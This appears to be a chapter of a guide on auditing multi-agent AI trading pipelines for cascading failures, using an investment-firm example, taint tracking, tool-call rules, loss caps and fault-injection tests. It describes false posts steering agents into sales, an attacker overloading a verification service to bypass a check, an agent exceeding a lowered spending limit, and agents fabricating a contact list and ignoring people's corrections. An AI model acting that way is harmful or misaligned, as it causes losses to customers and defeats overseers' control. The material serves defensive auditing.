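A firm's own list of programs will usually leave out some consumers. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state whose anti-theft device disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The device worked correctly, but its designers had apparently not considered ferries. Cars disabled themselves on moving ferries, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks could remove them.

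At the investment firm, access logs and contracts show two more groups of consumers. A partner firm buys the risk score, and its trading program also sells when the score passes 80. About 2,000 customers have connected their own agents to the alerts, and some of those agents can trade. The score has a fan-out of three (the order agent, the alert program and the partner's program), and each alert has a fan-out of up to 2,000.

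The auditor should also find out how each consumer interprets the output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, warns that two organisations can give the same data field different meanings. The investment firm might intend a score of 80 as a reason to look more closely, while the partner's program treats it as a reason to sell.

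Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents into those governed by one organisation, by several organisations under shared rules, or by no common authority. This helps the auditor decide who can add a missing check. The firm can put one in front of its own order agent and negotiate one with the partner. It has no authority over the customers' agents, though it can change or delay the alerts they receive. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation may believe it governs the whole system when a customer or supplier has connected its own agent.

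### Inputs, actions and checks

The auditor marks every input that someone outside the firm could change. These include public posts and share prices, which people can move by trading. They also include news wires, since a hacker can take over a reputable account.

Taint tracking software can help follow those inputs. It tags each piece of data with its source and copies the tag to anything it produces from that data. The order agent would then receive a risk score of 91 along with the tag "public post".

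Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) combine this technique with STPA in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They propose labels that show what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A separate program intercepts each tool call and applies rules that block it, require a further step, allow it or refer it to a person. The investment firm could block sales that depend only on public posts, require a customer alert after every sale, allow small sales that a verified source supports, and ask an employee about the rest.

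A language model may process hundreds of items together, and any of them could influence what it writes. If the software copies every tag to every output, nearly everything is marked as untrusted. If it tries to work out which items mattered, it may remove a tag that should have stayed. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that labels often take a lot of work to assign by hand or depend on unreliable guesses. They tested their design only in a mathematical model of a calendar agent. A program searched sequences of actions up to a set length and found leaks of private data without the rules but none with them. That supports the logic of the design, but it doesn't show that the labels would be correct in a working system.

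An action is hard to undo if the firm can't reverse it alone, as with a completed sale or a sent message. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation, reversing it takes cooperation, a contract dispute or the law, all far slower than software. A cooling-off period before the commitment takes effect would let the firm cancel it without anyone else's help.

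For each supposed check, the auditor needs to establish who supplies its evidence, whether it can stop the action, and whether it runs at the right time. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a purchasing agent confirms its $20,000 spending limit at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. Its owner then lowers the limit to $10,000, but the agent closes a deal above the new limit because it never rechecks it.

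### One check on four paths

The firm's diagram contains five paths from an outside input to an action that is hard to undo. Time to act is the delay between the input and the action. Time to stop is the delay between the first wrong action and the point after which no more can occur.

| Path | Depth now | Depth with a check after the risk program | Time to act | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
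| Public post to the firm's own sale | 3 | 1 | 8 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Public post to customer alert | 3 | 1 | 10 seconds | Nobody can recall a sent alert |
| Public post to the partner's sale | 3 | 1 | Unknown | 40 minutes, by telephone |
| Public post to sales by customers' agents | 4 | 2 | Varies | Depends on each customer |
| Share price to the firm's own sale | 1 | 1 | 1 second | 12 minutes |

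Staff need seven of the 12 minutes to notice the problem, three to decide what to do and two to block new orders. The first sale takes only eight seconds, so they can limit the loss but can't prevent that sale. They must also make sure they have stopped everything, because Reid and colleagues warn that an agent can keep running after somebody shuts down the agent that started it.

The new check holds any score above 80 until a program finds a matching statement from the company, the stock exchange or a court. It shortens four paths because they all pass through the risk program. A check right before the firm's own sale would reduce the depth of the first path to 0 and catch mistakes by the order agent, such as selling ten times too many shares, but it would not affect the alerts or the partner's sales. The firm may want both checks, although holding a score delays the response to true bad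 news.

The new check and the tags on public posts don't affect the path from the share price to the order agent. If a false report frightens other investors and the price falls 15%, the order agent will sell even though the firm's own risk score is on hold. Its sales may push the price down further.

Feedback of this kind is among the concerns of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. Its list of ten main risks for AI agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), includes cascading failures, described as false signals that spread through automated pipelines with growing effects. Snyk's *Cascading Failures* explains that this entry covers how a fault spreads, while other entries cover where it began, so it is a natural source for measuring fan-out. According to SecureFlag's summary, the recommended measures include checks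 before high-risk actions, limits on speed, and automatic cut-offs between the program that plans an action and the one that carries it out.

The entry on cascading failures has less supporting evidence than some of the others. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give an example incident for six of the ten risks, but not for this one.

### How much could one false report cost?

A simple formula estimates the most that a path could lose before anyone stops it:

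maximum loss = loss per minute × minutes to stop

Suppose a false story pushes a share price down by 10%, and the order agent sells $500,000 of the shares a minute at the lower price. If the price then recovers, each minute of selling has cost customers about $50,000. If it takes 12 minutes to stop the agent, the maximum loss is about $50,000 × 12 = $600,000.

The firm could halve the time to stop, which would save $300,000, or it could cap assumed losses at $100,000. Before each order, a separate program assumes that the sale will lose 10%, adds that amount to a running total and blocks the order if the total would pass the cap. The order agent can then sell only $1 million of shares, which takes two minutes, and the other ten minutes add no losses. Without the cap, staff would have to notice the problem and stop the selling within two minutes for the same result.

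The cap works only if the program enforces it before the sale. Knight Capital's risk monitor could not block orders, and the firm lost about $10 million a minute.

The maximum also depends on the assumptions. If the story pushes the price down by 20%, the same $1 million of sales will lose $200,000. A cap that resets every morning allows the same loss each day. The formula also leaves out losses at the partner firm and among customers whose own agents sell. For an action that happens all at once, such as a single payment, the loss doesn't depend on the time to stop, so the auditor should use the largest payment the system allows.

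### Testing without real orders

The diagram shows what the auditor believes about the pipeline, and some of it will probably be wrong. To test the diagram, the firm builds a copy of the pipeline that sends orders to a simulated exchange and alerts to a test mailbox. The copy should have no live passwords and no connection to the real market. It also needs its own data, since one of Knight's trading desks lost millions by trading on data left over from a drill.

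The auditor then adds a harmless news item about an invented company, with a unique code in the text. Searching the logs for that code shows where the item went, up to the point where the risk program turns the summary into a number. To trace its effects further, the auditor can use the tags on the data, or run the copy with and without the item and compare the results. Because a language model's answers vary, each version needs several runs. If an order or alert appears that can't be traced to the item on the diagram, the diagram is missing an arrow.

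The audit also needs to test how the checks behave when part of the pipeline fails. Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults where one part hands work to another, such as a missing agent, a late reply or two contradictory results. At the investment firm, the auditor would switch off the service that looks for company statements and see whether high scores stay on hold. If the pipeline releases them whenever that service fails, an attacker could get past the check by overloading the service.

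Where people approve actions, Reid and colleagues suggest putting known errors among the genuine requests. Reviewers can be tested under their normal workload and again with plenty of time, and the difference in how many errors they catch shows how much the workload weakens the check. Staff can also rehearse an emergency stop to measure how long it takes, rather than guessing.

The firm can't copy the partner's trading program. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations in this position either test their systems together or build a plausible imitation of the partner's program, though an imitation gives less reliable results.

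According to the *Runaway Audit* checklist, the operator should repeat the audit after adding an agent, giving an agent more tools or changing how it retries failed tasks. A new model from a supplier should also prompt a new audit, even if the pipeline diagram hasn't changed. SecureFlag's summary adds a useful routine for checking new permissions, which is to rerun recent actions in an isolated copy and refuse the permissions if the possible damage exceeds a safe limit.

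### When the count misleads

A longer path isn't always more dangerous. In Wang and Saxena's trading tests, false news changed 75% of decisions with a single agent but only 28% when it passed through a chain of agents. In other experiments, a wrong figure became harder to detect as it moved along a chain. The danger depends on what each stage does with the evidence, which depth doesn't measure.

The shape of the system also matters. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises MAS-FIRE, a study that introduced 15 types of fault into teams of agents. Straight-line pipelines were extremely vulnerable, while systems that repeatedly revised their work scored 79–91%. For a fault called "blind trust", GPT-5 scored 6.3% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%, which Meiklejohn attributes to GPT-5's strict compliance. Replacing one model with the other could therefore change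 the risk greatly without changing the coupling depth.

A one-step path can be the most dangerous. At the investment firm, the path from the share price has a depth of 1, but it could lose more money than the path from a public post. The share-price path is triggered only after a 15% fall, so if the order agent sells at the same rate and the price then recovers, the maximum loss is about $75,000 × 12 = $900,000. The software that lost Mango Markets about $110 million also acted directly on a price. The auditor should rank paths by maximum loss first, then use depth to see where a check is missing.

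The count also treats every independent check as perfect. A check that misses 40% of false reports shortens a path as much as one that misses 1%, so the auditor should record the measured error rate beside each check.

Several checks may amount to only one if they use the same model or the same feed. Separate models can also make similar mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among four wrong answers would agree only 25% of the time.

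Checks that use models from different companies can still fail together if they rely on the same evidence. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name in a shared folder. Other agents, running on different models, treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The auditor should record the model and the source of evidence for each check, and count checks that share either one as a single check until tests show otherwise.

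### Do such audits prevent losses?

There is reasonable evidence that STPA finds hazards, but much less that it prevents losses. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios the older methods did and many more, at a lower cost. In some comparisons, the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA identified its cause. These comparisons are a good test because the analysts could not work backwards from the accident. But Leveson and Thomas advocate the method, and finding more scenarios may not lead to fewer losses.

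*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes Google's adoption of STPA for its production software. One incident at Google closely parallels the pipelines discussed here, although it involved no attacker or language model. In 2021 an automatic program received incorrect data about how much computing capacity a service was using, and set the service's allowance far too low. The reduction did not take effect for weeks, but nobody caught the error in that time, and it caused a major outage. An audit that recorded the time to act would have shown that there was plenty of time for a check, though this is easier to see after the outage than it would have been before.

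In conference slides published by the computing association USENIX (2025), Google engineers also claim that an incident "never happened" because they had used STPA to find and fix the design flaws. They may well be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the fixes.

No study appears to compare losses at firms that audit their agent pipelines with losses at similar firms that don't. Such a study would be hard to do because, as Reid and colleagues note, companies rarely publish the failures they discover internally. A review alone is also weak evidence of safety, since Knight reviewed its controls without considering that its router might malfunction.

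A firm can still measure whether an audit has improved its own response. If new alarms and rehearsals cut the time to stop from 12 minutes to four, the investment firm's maximum loss without a cap after a 10% price fall drops from $600,000 to $200,000. This assumes that staff react as quickly in a real emergency as in the rehearsal.
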